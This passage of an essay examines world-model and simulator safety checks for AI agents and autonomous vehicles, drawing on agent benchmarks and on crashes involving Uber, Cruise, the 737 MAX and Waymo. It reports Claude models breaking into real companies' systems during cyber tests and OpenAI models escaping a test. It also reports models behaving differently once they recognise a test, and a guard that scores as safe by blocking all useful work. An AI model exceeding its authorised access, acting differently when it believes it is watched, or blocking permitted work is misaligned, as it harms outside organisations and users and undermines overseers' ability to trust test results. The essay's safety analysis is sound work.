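The household results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional predictor there, yet its safe success rate was 22.0 per cent with the option and 27.5 per cent without it. Mentioning the tool might have changed its behaviour, but the gap could also be due to chance. GLM's fall from 28.29 to 21.15 per cent is consistent with 43 safe successes in 152 runs and 33 in 156. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

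Gemini's rise from 20.38 to 32.98 per cent, apparently the best household result, is consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 runs and 31 in 94. If those are the true counts, enforced checking produced no more safe successes, and the percentage rose because the researchers scored fewer runs. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that enforced prediction reduces rule-breaking in digital work, but little evidence either way about household tasks.

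### How a guard can score well by stopping the work

In a further test, the researchers reversed the predictions, so the guard treated an action as risky when the world model predicted it was safe, and vice versa. With Qwen as the acting model, the safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with correct predictions, but the completion score fell to 13.7. With Gemini, the safety score was a perfect 100 and the completion score was 4.7.

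For example, a task might have ten steps, of which only the last, publishing a report that contains private names, breaks a rule. The reversed guard would allow that step, but it blocks the first one, opening the report, because that step is harmless. The agent proposes other harmless actions, and the guard blocks those too, until the agent runs out of attempts. No names leak because the agent never reaches the publishing step.

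A safety score alone can't distinguish this guard from a good one. Counting only the tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule shows the difference, because an agent that does nothing scores zero. By that measure, SafePred raised the acting agent's score on OS-Harm from 22 to 34 per cent, but the agent still failed to complete about two-thirds of the tasks safely.

In another version, Zhao and colleagues kept the verdict on each action but replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark about folders. Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5, while both of Gemini's scores fell. The guard was still blocking the same kinds of action, so Qwen's result mainly shows that its safety came from the blocking, while the explanations helped it find another way to complete the task. Zhao and colleagues instead take Qwen's result as a sign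 that agents don't really use the content of predictions.

### Risks several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recordings of earlier runs. Each predictor received the run up to a certain point and the next proposed action, then predicted whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The later action could be up to five steps after the proposed one in digital work and up to two in household tasks.

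An agent might open an internal report, draft a summary and then publish a version with people's names in it. Before the agent opens the report, the predictor has to predict that the agent will publish a version and that the names will still be in it. If it predicts each next action correctly 80 per cent of the time, it predicts the next five all correctly only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵).

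Several predictors had much lower recall for later actions than for the proposed one. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable, for the same reason that the collision simulator with 40 per cent recall was 99.4 per cent accurate. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to simulate agents' environments, kept comparatively steady recall when it judged the later action directly.

Predicting the future one step at a time didn't reliably help either. When Qwen3.5-27B had the full rules and predicted five steps beyond the proposed action, the step-by-step method had higher accuracy but lower recall than a direct answer.

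### Good forecasts that agents misuse

To prevent harm, a forecast also has to change what the agent does. When the agents could choose whether to consult a forecast during digital tasks, they did so in 25 to 47 per cent of runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the rate at which they corrected an unsafe action to a safe one was between 0 and 20 per cent.

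In one of the household runs, a correct warning did not prevent a dangerous action. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch it could use. It then proposed pouring again, although the danger had not changed. The world model's output still described the strip as live, but this time gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

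Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested agents that played grid games, found their way through rooms and moved objects with a simulated robot arm. The agents could try an action in a "world model" before taking it. This was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions contained no errors. Even so, average success fell for six of the nine AI models, rose by one or two percentage points for two and stayed the same for one. Forcing the agents to test each action in the copy before taking it made the results worse.

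The share of tasks in which an agent used the copy ranged from 7 per cent for one model to almost 100 per cent for another. More use was generally associated with less success, perhaps because confused agents kept consulting the copy. The agents often repeated the same trial or replanned without making progress. They also tended to test a single idea to confirm it. Qian and colleagues suggest having them try several alternatives and compare the results, as Winfield's consequence engine already did.

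The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tasks measured safety. But the experiment shows that a perfect forecast isn't enough when the agent decides how to use it.

### Running the command in a copy

Engineers can often run a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the computer or service, instead of predicting its result. In the Python example, they would copy the disk, change the base version on the copy and start the package manager there. If it crashes, the real computer is unaffected. The copy runs the same programs as the original, so there is hardly any reality gap for anything inside it.

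For digital work, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with test runs. The guard ran each proposed action in a sandboxed copy of the current state, checked the outcome against the rules, and then decided whether to allow the action in the main environment.

| Acting model | Safety: prediction | Safety: copy | Completion: prediction | Completion: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
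| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

The copy was clearly better for Gemini but made little difference to safety for the other two models, and all three still broke rules. A copy shows what one command does now, but a series of commands can be harmful even if each one passes. In a copy, the agent in DreamGuard's example could move the internal file to the shared workspace without exposing it to anyone.

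A copy also leaves out most of what happens beyond the computer. It can show that an email was sent, but not what the person who reads it will do. It can include a stand-in for a bank's payment service, but an engineer has to write the stand-in's behaviour, which brings back the reality gap between the simulation and the real service. The copy also misses harm that appears months later. If an agent deletes old log files, the copy shows that disk space was freed, but not that an investigator will later need those logs to find out who opened a patient's records.

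Even when a copy of the system shows exactly what a command will change, the harm may depend on a fact stored elsewhere. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) used a language model to simulate a phone, with written rules for what each action does. When an agent deletes a file, the simulator responds the same way whether or not a backup exists, but the user loses the document only if there is no backup. The check therefore has to determine whether a backup exists before the agent deletes the file.

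The simulator was 98.6 per cent consistent, meaning it gave nearly the same results when the researchers repeated the same actions. Consistency doesn't measure accuracy, because a simulator that always ignored backups would make the same mistake every time.

Agents can't be relied on to look for such facts themselves. In the 56 scenarios where a careless action could cause severe, irreversible harm, the best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.5, met every requirement in only half. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower. Newer models may also do better.

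### A closed test that was connected to the internet

Engineers also use sandboxes to test agents before release, letting the agent itself work in an artificial environment for hours. This is safe only if the environment is closed. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests with it, had left the machines connected.

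In the most serious case, a fictional company in the test shared its name with a real internet domain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the model entered the real company's systems in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another case, the model's actions affected 15 real systems outside the test.

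The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. It started the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

A predictive guard might not have helped, because it would have had no reason to expect harm to anyone outside if its description of the situation also listed the network as closed. Engineers can check that the network is closed by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before every run. They can also block outside connections with separate equipment, so that one wrong setting doesn't connect the test to the internet. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent may also be able to mislead its predictor.

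### When a model recognises a test

The July incidents also show that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it takes its surroundings to be real. In two of the four runs against the real company, the model wrongly concluded that the testers had included the company on purpose. Anthropic said that an older model sometimes continued after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while its latest model stopped once it recognised this (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Claude Mistook the Open Internet for a CTF*, 2026). This evidence is Anthropic's own account of a handful of runs from an accident, so it can't show how often models recognise tests in general.

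Tests can also understate harm, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. This mistake is more dangerous than overstating harm for anyone relying on the results. Suppose a model never takes a harmful action when it recognises a test, but does so in 5 per cent of all other situations. If it recognises 40 per cent of the tests, the testers will see harm in 0.6 × 5, or 3 per cent, of runs. If it recognises 90 per cent, they will see harm in 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true rate.

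Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model told that it is in a security exercise may attack a system that it would leave alone in ordinary work. Engineers can look for bias in either direction by comparing test runs with records of the same model doing similar work for real users. If the agent asks for permission before deleting files in 95 per cent of tests but only 60 per cent of real sessions, the test results don't describe how it will behave on someone's computer.

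## Harms that nobody put in the model

Engineers can correct a biased test if they have records of real use to compare it with. An unmodelled effect, which is something that happens in the world but that the simulator cannot produce, is harder to correct because the results show no sign of it. Anthropic's testers encountered one when they described a network as closed although it was connected to the internet.

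Suppose a hospital robot mops corridors at night. For every 100,000 corridors it cleans, it injures one person by bumping into them, and 50 people slip and hurt themselves on the wet floor it leaves behind. Its simulator accurately models the robot, the walls and the people moving around, but treats every floor as dry.

| Simulated corridors | Expected collisions | Estimated injuries per 100,000 (95% interval) | True injuries per 100,000 |
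|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 51 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 51 |

The true injury rate is c + u, where c is the rate from collisions and u is the rate from everything the simulator leaves out, such as slips. More runs, a shorter time step or a better model of the robot's bumper would improve the estimate of c, but the estimate of u would stay at zero. Physical tests matched to the simulation can also miss slips if engineers run them with dummies on a dry laboratory floor.

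### Deciding what to include

Someone decided that this simulator needed walls and people but not wet floors. Davis and Marcus point out that people usually make such decisions by hand before the simulation starts. They give the example of someone pouring lemonade from a thermos in the middle of a country fair. A program that simulates the pouring can ignore the Ferris wheel and the hot-dog stands, but something first has to establish that they don't matter, and Davis and Marcus find it hard to see how simulation could do that.

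An engineer can use simulation to test whether a particular thing matters, for instance by running the corridor with a wet floor and again with a dry one. But the engineer must first think of the wet floor and then write rules for how people slip. Including everything isn't practical. Thirty optional features, each present or absent, give more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to run at one per second and would still cover only the features somebody had listed. Davis and Marcus conclude that setting up a simulation and interpreting its output can be much harder than running it.

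They connect this to the frame problem, which began as a technical puzzle in logic-based AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a program that has two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving it changes its position. If the program paints a box blue and moves it to the garden, it can't conclude that the box is still blue, because neither rule rules out moving a box also changing its colour. A programmer could add a rule for every such non-effect, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 rules. Researchers have largely solved this version by having programs assume that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it changed.

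That assumption can hide a harm. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates the cup's position in its database. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it moved too, but the robot may not update the spoon's position because the task didn't involve a spoon. If the cup held a sharp knife instead, the robot could hand the cup to someone with no record that the knife was there.

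Philosophers use the term for a wider question: how anyone picks out the relevant consequences of an action. What counts as relevant depends on the context. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the empty patch of shelf matters instead. Hubert Dreyfus argued that recognising the context requires a broader context, and so on without end. Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant, so nobody can draw the boundary in advance.

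One reply is that people also overlook consequences, and a program needn't do better than they do. Fodor answered that this still doesn't explain where to draw the boundary. For an engineer, the reply is fair, since a check that catches most harms is worth having, but Fodor's answer still applies to the harms it misses. The engineer has to draw the boundary somewhere, and running the simulator won't show whether it is in the right place.

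### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

Models often omit some of the ways people behave. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

The car's software predicted where each object would go from its type and its earlier positions. According to the NTSB, the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification:

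| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

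The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design didn't consider jaywalking pedestrians. Each time the classification changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers 5.9 metres in 4.2 seconds, or almost one and a half lanes of that road.

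Uber's car was still 74 metres from the woman 3.9 seconds before the impact, and under its own braking limits it could have stopped in about 42 metres. By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it was too late to stop. The software then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

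Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers in its predictions, even though the company's staff knew about them. Test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained its drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed in the wrong place.

The NTSB describes simulations that Volvo and Uber ran after the crash. Volvo, which made the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo tested 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction and assumed perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated a newer version of its software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. Both companies could simulate the situation once they knew to include it. But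 the NTSB's findings concern the prediction software in the car, so they don't establish that Uber's test simulator had the same gap before the crash.

Software can also mispredict how a vehicle it recognises will move. In March 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, ran into a bus with a hinge in the middle in San Francisco. The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash* quotes Cruise as saying its software had trouble predicting the "unique movements of articulated vehicles".

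### What the car does after a collision

Just over six months later, another Cruise car seriously injured a woman by moving after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator.

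Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that its cars either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on features such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software misclassified this impact as a side collision, so it chose to pull over. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. The car could therefore have scored well on a test of pedestrian tracking.

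If a simulation ends at the first contact and looks up the injury risk for that impact speed, it can't include anything the car does next. Running it for another 30 seconds might help if the simulator can represent a person under a car, but making it more accurate up to the moment of contact won't.

Cruise's recall filings don't describe what its simulations had covered before the crash. Afterwards, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing driving records and running simulations to find out how often a similar collision could happen. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that one with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, 10 million miles of randomly generated driving would have a chance of about 10 to 63 per cent of including at least one, and no chance if the simulation always stopped at first contact.

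### Pilots facing several alarms at once

Before the 737 MAX accidents, Boeing used a simulator with real pilots in its safety assessment of the airliner. The aircraft had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

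To find out whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing moved the simulated aircraft's stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, as MCAS would and observed how the pilots responded. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the aircraft's safety assessment found that Boeing had not simulated the faulty sensor itself. On a real flight, the same fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews on the two flights therefore faced several alarms at once, instead of the single problem that pilots had to diagnose in the simulator.

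The delay this causes can be critical. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. If a pilot responded after four seconds, as Boeing assumed, the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. After ten seconds, it would have moved the full 2.5.

A US House of Representatives inquiry reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. This was a warning even without the extra alarms, and it would have been stronger if Boeing had simulated the cause of the fault instead of only one of its effects.

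### When every car needs help at once

A fleet can fail in ways that a simulation of one car can't show. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and Waymo's cars blocked streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

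Suppose 500 cars share 10 remote workers, who can together handle 600 requests an hour. Normally, each car asks for help once every five hours, so the workers receive about 100 requests an hour and answer promptly. During a power cut, each car asks twice per hour of driving. If all 500 kept moving, they would send 1,000 requests an hour, so a queue forms. The queue grows until about 200 cars are waiting, when the other 300 send only the 600 requests an hour that the workers can handle. Each car that asks for help then waits about 20 minutes, blocking the road.

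A simulation with one car at a dark light would show it waiting for a minute and then driving on. To predict the blockage, engineers would have to simulate the whole fleet and the remote workers. Waymo didn't say in its account whether it had run such a simulation.

Simulating each car separately also hides failures with a shared cause. If each of 100 cars independently had a 1 per cent chance of being stopped at a given moment, the chance of all 100 being stopped at once would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰. But in Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

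### Floods and smoke

Some of the omitted hazards are road conditions. Engadget reports that Waymo issued a recall in 2026 after several of its robotaxis drove into flooded streets. In July, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency.

A simulator can show water on a road without modelling what water does to a car. Suppose a car weighs 2,450 kilograms and its body is a watertight box 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide. Each centimetre of water above the car's underside supports about 89 kilograms, so the car starts to float when the water is about 27 centimetres above the underside, or 45 centimetres deep if the underside is 18 centimetres off the ground. In a simulator that treats water as a shiny road surface, the car drives through 45 centimetres of water as safely as through 5.

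Engadget doesn't report what either company had simulated. In February, Waymo had already shown a flooded street generated by its world model, so it could at least produce images of floods. The gap may have been in the driving software, the choice of tests or the behavior of the simulated water, and the recall alone doesn't show which.

### Starting from the commands

Engineers have several ways to look for omissions without waiting for an accident. One is hazard analysis, in which they reason backwards from a harm to what could cause it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a version called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts begin with the harms they want to prevent and draw a diagram of what controls what. Then they take each command a controller can give and ask four standard questions about when it would be dangerous. Finally,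 they look for reasons the controller might give it anyway.

For the Cruise car, the harm is an injury to someone outside the car, and one of the commands is "pull over after a collision":

| Question | Possible danger |
|---|---|
| What if the software doesn't give the command? | The car stands in fast traffic and another vehicle hits it |
| What if it does? | The car moves while someone is underneath |
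| What if the timing is wrong? | The car moves before the software has established where the person is |
| What if the command lasts too long or ends too soon? | The car keeps moving after someone is caught, or stops halfway across a lane |

The second row leads to the rule that after a collision, the car must not move until the software has established that nobody is under it or caught on it. The analysts then ask how the software could break this rule, and they can draw several possibilities from the investigations of the real crash. The software could misjudge which part of the car was hit. It could lose track of the person after the impact, as a Carnegie Mellon analysis found, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. It could also be wrong about which lane the car is in. CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after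 pedestrian collision* reports that a mapping error kept the car from registering that it was already in the outermost lane, although this was not a leading cause.

Engineers can turn each answer into a situation to simulate. The method is useful because a car's software has a fairly short list of commands, whereas nobody can list everything that might be on a road. Hindsight makes this example look easier than it would have been in 2022. Still, an analyst who asks when it would be dangerous to move after a collision only needs to think of a person under the car, not foresee a second car throwing someone into the lane.

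### Searching for unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers cars that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. Uber's car in Tempe is an example, because its sensors and computers were all working. Under the standard, engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
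| Known | An ordinary crossing in daylight | A jaywalker, once engineers have identified the problem |
| Unknown | An odd situation that the car happens to handle | A jaywalker, before anyone has identified the problem |

Engineers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car can drive. They look for unknown ones by driving in new places, studying accidents and trying new combinations of conditions. When they find one, they add it to the known hazards, fix it and test the fix. They also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, since they can't show that no unknown hazards are left.

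Simulation is good at finding unknown combinations of known conditions. Twenty conditions, such as rain, low sun and a parked lorry, make 1,140 combinations of three, and a computer can try them all. If nobody has listed a twenty-first condition, such as smoke, the computer will miss the 190 combinations of three that include it. Experts can also leave out a condition because they believe it can't happen, as NASA did with large pieces of foam before the loss of Columbia.

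### What incident reports add

Reports of real incidents aren't limited to what engineers imagined. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Two such reports of crashes with pedestrians led NHTSA to investigate Cruise, and public reports described two more cases in which Cruise cars encroached on people in crosswalks.

Incident reports can also include injuries that crash statistics leave out. Engadget describes how TechCrunch used workplace injury records to show that Waymo and Zoox cars had injured dozens of test drivers in 2025. Drivers got sprains and whiplash when the cars stopped suddenly, often because the software had detected debris that wasn't there. A simulation that checks for injuries only when the car hits something will count these stops as harmless.

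Reports help only if they include the harm missing from the model. By the morning after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. In their first meetings with regulators, the leaders played or tried to play a video of the crash and did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that internet problems had probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly and in full. FreightWaves reports that Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A simulation built from the incomplete account would have ended at the first stop, before the dragging began.

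### Estimating how much is still unseen

Incident reports can also give a rough idea of how many surprises remain. Suppose a company has records of 10,000 incidents and has sorted them by type. Some types, such as rear-end collisions at traffic lights, appear hundreds of times, but 50 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next incident will be of a new type:

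P(new) ≈ N₁/N = 50/10,000 = 0.5 per cent

Here N is the number of incidents and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. To see why this works, suppose that one of the 10,000 incidents, picked at random, was the last to happen. Its type would have been new only if no other incident shared it, which is true of 50 of the 10,000.

If another 20 types appear exactly twice, the 95 per cent interval for the estimate runs from about 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, the company should expect about one new type in its next 200 incidents.

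This result holds only if conditions stay the same. If the company expands from Phoenix to a city with snow, the next incident comes from a different mix, and the old records are little help in predicting it. The result also depends on how finely the company sorts its incidents, because splitting "hit a parked vehicle" into cars, vans and lorries can create more types that appear once. It also doesn't measure severity, so the new type could be a scratched mirror or a death.

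The company can't avoid these limits by using simulated incidents instead. Suppose its simulator can produce 300 types of incident. After enough runs, every type will have appeared at least twice, so N₁ will be zero and the estimate will be 0 per cent. That is correct for the simulator, which has no new types left to produce, but it doesn't measure how often new types will occur on the road.

### When predictions and observations disagree

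A system can also look for unmodelled effects while it is operating. A prediction-mismatch monitor compares what the system predicted a moment ago with what its sensors now report. For an object's position, it can calculate

mismatch = |observed − predicted| / σ

where σ is the usual size of the prediction error. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the monitor warns that something is happening that the model doesn't account for, even if nobody knows what it is.

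In Tempe, 5.2 seconds before the impact, the software predicted that the unknown object would stay still. A second later, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second would have been 1.4 metres from the predicted position. If σ is 10 centimetres, the mismatch is 14. A monitor could therefore have raised an alarm about four seconds before the impact, without a rule about jaywalking. But it would have needed to keep the object's earlier positions, which Uber's software ignored whenever the classification changed.

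A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more harms. Suppose the monitor checks 50 objects ten times per second and the errors follow a bell curve. Random errors will then cause a false alarm about every 32 seconds with a threshold of 4 standard deviations, and about every hour with a threshold of 5. Large errors are often more common in practice than a bell curve predicts, so engineers should set the threshold using data from recorded driving.

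The monitor can detect only effects on something the system measures, so it misses people slipping on the floor behind the mopping robot while the robot moves exactly as predicted. An alarm also has to trigger a safe response. Stopping would have been right in Tempe, but a car that stops whenever it meets something unexpected can block an ambulance. An opinion piece on Streetsblog argues that American safety standards should require manufacturers to show what their cars do in situations outside their normal rules, including how someone with authority can intervene. Such a test would be useful because nobody would have to predict every cause.

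### Do learned world models escape their designers' blind spots?

A world model trained on videos or text from millions of people may contain hazards that no engineer would have listed. Waymo's world model, for example, could generate floating furniture without anyone writing a rule for it. This is a real advantage over a hand-written simulator, but it does not fully solve the problem of harms missing from the model.

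People seldom record some kinds of harm. A video of a robot mopping a corridor usually ends before anyone slips. Few videos show what is underneath a car after a crash, or what happens to a patient whose ambulance arrived late. Engineers also choose the starting scene, the length of the simulation and what counts as harm. A model that can generate a flood will do so only if someone asks for one or generates enough scenes for one to turn up by chance.

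Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model used as a safety check has to represent people's minds and social lives as well as the physical world, because an AI system's actions affect all of them. The 737 MAX and the power cut support this, since both failures depended on how people responded. Worden also argues that testing can't establish that a large neural network is safe, because passing a test gives no information about any other case. This goes too far, because if engineers draw 120 test cases at random from the situations the network will face and it passes them all, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 2.5 per cent. His argument is much stronger for situations that the test cases don't represent, which is where unmodelled effects occur.

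Engineers can test whether a world model has a particular blind spot. They could collect 100 incidents that happened after the model's training data ends and give the model only the few seconds before each one. Then they could generate 1,000 continuations per incident and count how many of the 100 incidents appear in at least one continuation. The Cruise crash would count only if the continuations included both the impact and the dragging.

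An incident that doesn't appear in any continuation may just be rare. If its chance in that situation is 1 in 1,000, it will be missing from all 1,000 continuations about 37 per cent of the time. The engineers should also start the model in the middle of each missing incident, such as one with a person already under the car, and see whether it predicts an injury when the car moves. If it shows the car driving away and the person standing up unhurt, running more continuations won't help.

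## What a verdict of "safe" can guarantee

Even a world model that correctly predicts an injury to a person under a car gives only a probability. Someone still has to decide what probability is too high for the system to act. That limit depends on how serious an injury would be and on the consequences of stopping.

Let p be the predicted probability of harm, h the cost of the harm and s the cost of stopping. Acting costs p·h on average, so the system should stop when p·h is greater than s, or

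p > s/h

The blocking threshold is s/h, the cost of a stop divided by the cost of the injury. If stopping a delivery robot costs 50 cents in lost time and an injury costs $50,000, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. For a bruise that costs $500, it is 1 in 1,000.

This formula treats the two losses as if the same person suffered both, but the company loses the 50 cents and a passer-by gets the broken leg. A company can allow for this by giving more weight to injuries to outsiders, which lowers the threshold.

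### Most alarms are false

Many checks give only an alarm or a pass, so engineers have to work out how likely an injury is after each result. Suppose a robot considers 100,000 actions, 100 of which would hurt someone. Its check flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 1,998 |
| Passed | 10 | 97,902 |

Only about 1 alarm in 23 is real, because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. Blocking is still right for the delivery robot, since a risk of 1 in 23 is far above its threshold. But people who see 22 false alarms for each real one tend to stop trusting the check, or weaken it. Uber's car in Tempe waited a second before braking because the company was concerned about false alarms.

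About 1 in 9,800 of the actions that pass the check is harmful. That is about a tenth of the rate before the check, but still about ten times the robot's threshold, so by its own formula the robot shouldn't take these actions either. To reduce the risk to about 1 in 100,000, the check would need a recall of about 99 per cent.

As the robot becomes safer, a larger share of the alarms are false. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions are harmful, the same check detects 9 and still raises about 2,000 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 223 is real. Engineers can send the flagged actions to a slower, more detailed check. In the original example, a second check with the same error rates would cut the false alarms from 1,998 to about 40, but it would also wrongly clear 9 of the 90 harmful actions that the first check flagged. These figures assume the two checks make their mistakes independently.

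### When stopping is dangerous

A blocked robot has to do something else, and standing still isn't always safe. Suppose a driverless car on a motorway loses one of its sensors, and its simulator gives these risks of injury:

| Option | Risk of injury |
|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 1 in 2,000 |
| Carry on to the next exit | 1 in 20,000 |
| Pull onto the hard shoulder | 1 in 50,000 |

A fixed threshold of 1 in 100,000 would block all three options, but the car has to take one of them. If stopping carries its own risk q, the threshold becomes q + s/h. The risk of carrying on is well below that threshold when the only alternative is to stop in the lane, but if the hard shoulder is available, the car should use it.

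In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give a moving car as an example of a system that nobody can simply switch off. They recommend a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. The backup follows fewer safety rules and assumes less about the surroundings, because it takes over when the main system's assumptions may have failed. If both systems use the same map, one error in the map can disable both.

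Engineers also have to test the fallback as thoroughly as the actions it replaces. After a collision, Cruise's car carried out its fallback of pulling over and dragged a woman along the road. Some fallbacks are safe only for a while. An insulin pump can pause insulin delivery when it predicts low blood glucose, but people with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long.

### The optimizer's curse

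When several actions pass and the one with the lowest predicted risk is chosen, that prediction is probably too low, even if the simulator is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens whenever someone picks the best-looking of several uncertain estimates. An action can look safest because it is safe or because the simulator underestimated its risk, so choosing the lowest prediction tends to select underestimates.

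Suppose that every available action has a true risk of 5 per cent, and that the simulator's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Number of actions | Average of the lowest prediction | True risk of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 5% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5% |

With a threshold of 2 per cent, there is about a 75 per cent chance that at least one of 20 such actions wrongly passes. A consequence engine that tests more actions therefore needs a more accurate simulator, or it will approve more harmful actions.

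The optimizer's curse is strongest when the options are about equally good. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose estimates have a standard error of one unit. On average, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 units if all three are equally good, by 0.54 if their true values are one unit apart, and by 0.07 if they are three units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case because of an error in its simulation model. For a robot, the curse is worst when every action is about equally dangerous, which is also when wrongly passing an action as safe does the most damage.

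Choosing the action with the lowest predicted risk is still sensible if the errors are of similar size, but it is a mistake to take that prediction at face value. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what was known beforehand. If risks in similar situations average 5 per cent and vary by as much as the simulator's errors do, the correction moves each prediction halfway to 5 per cent, so a prediction of 1.3 per cent becomes about 3.2 per cent, which is above the threshold. The correction needs good data on the average and the spread, but engineers rarely have much data on injuries.

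### Ensembles, pessimism and familiar actions

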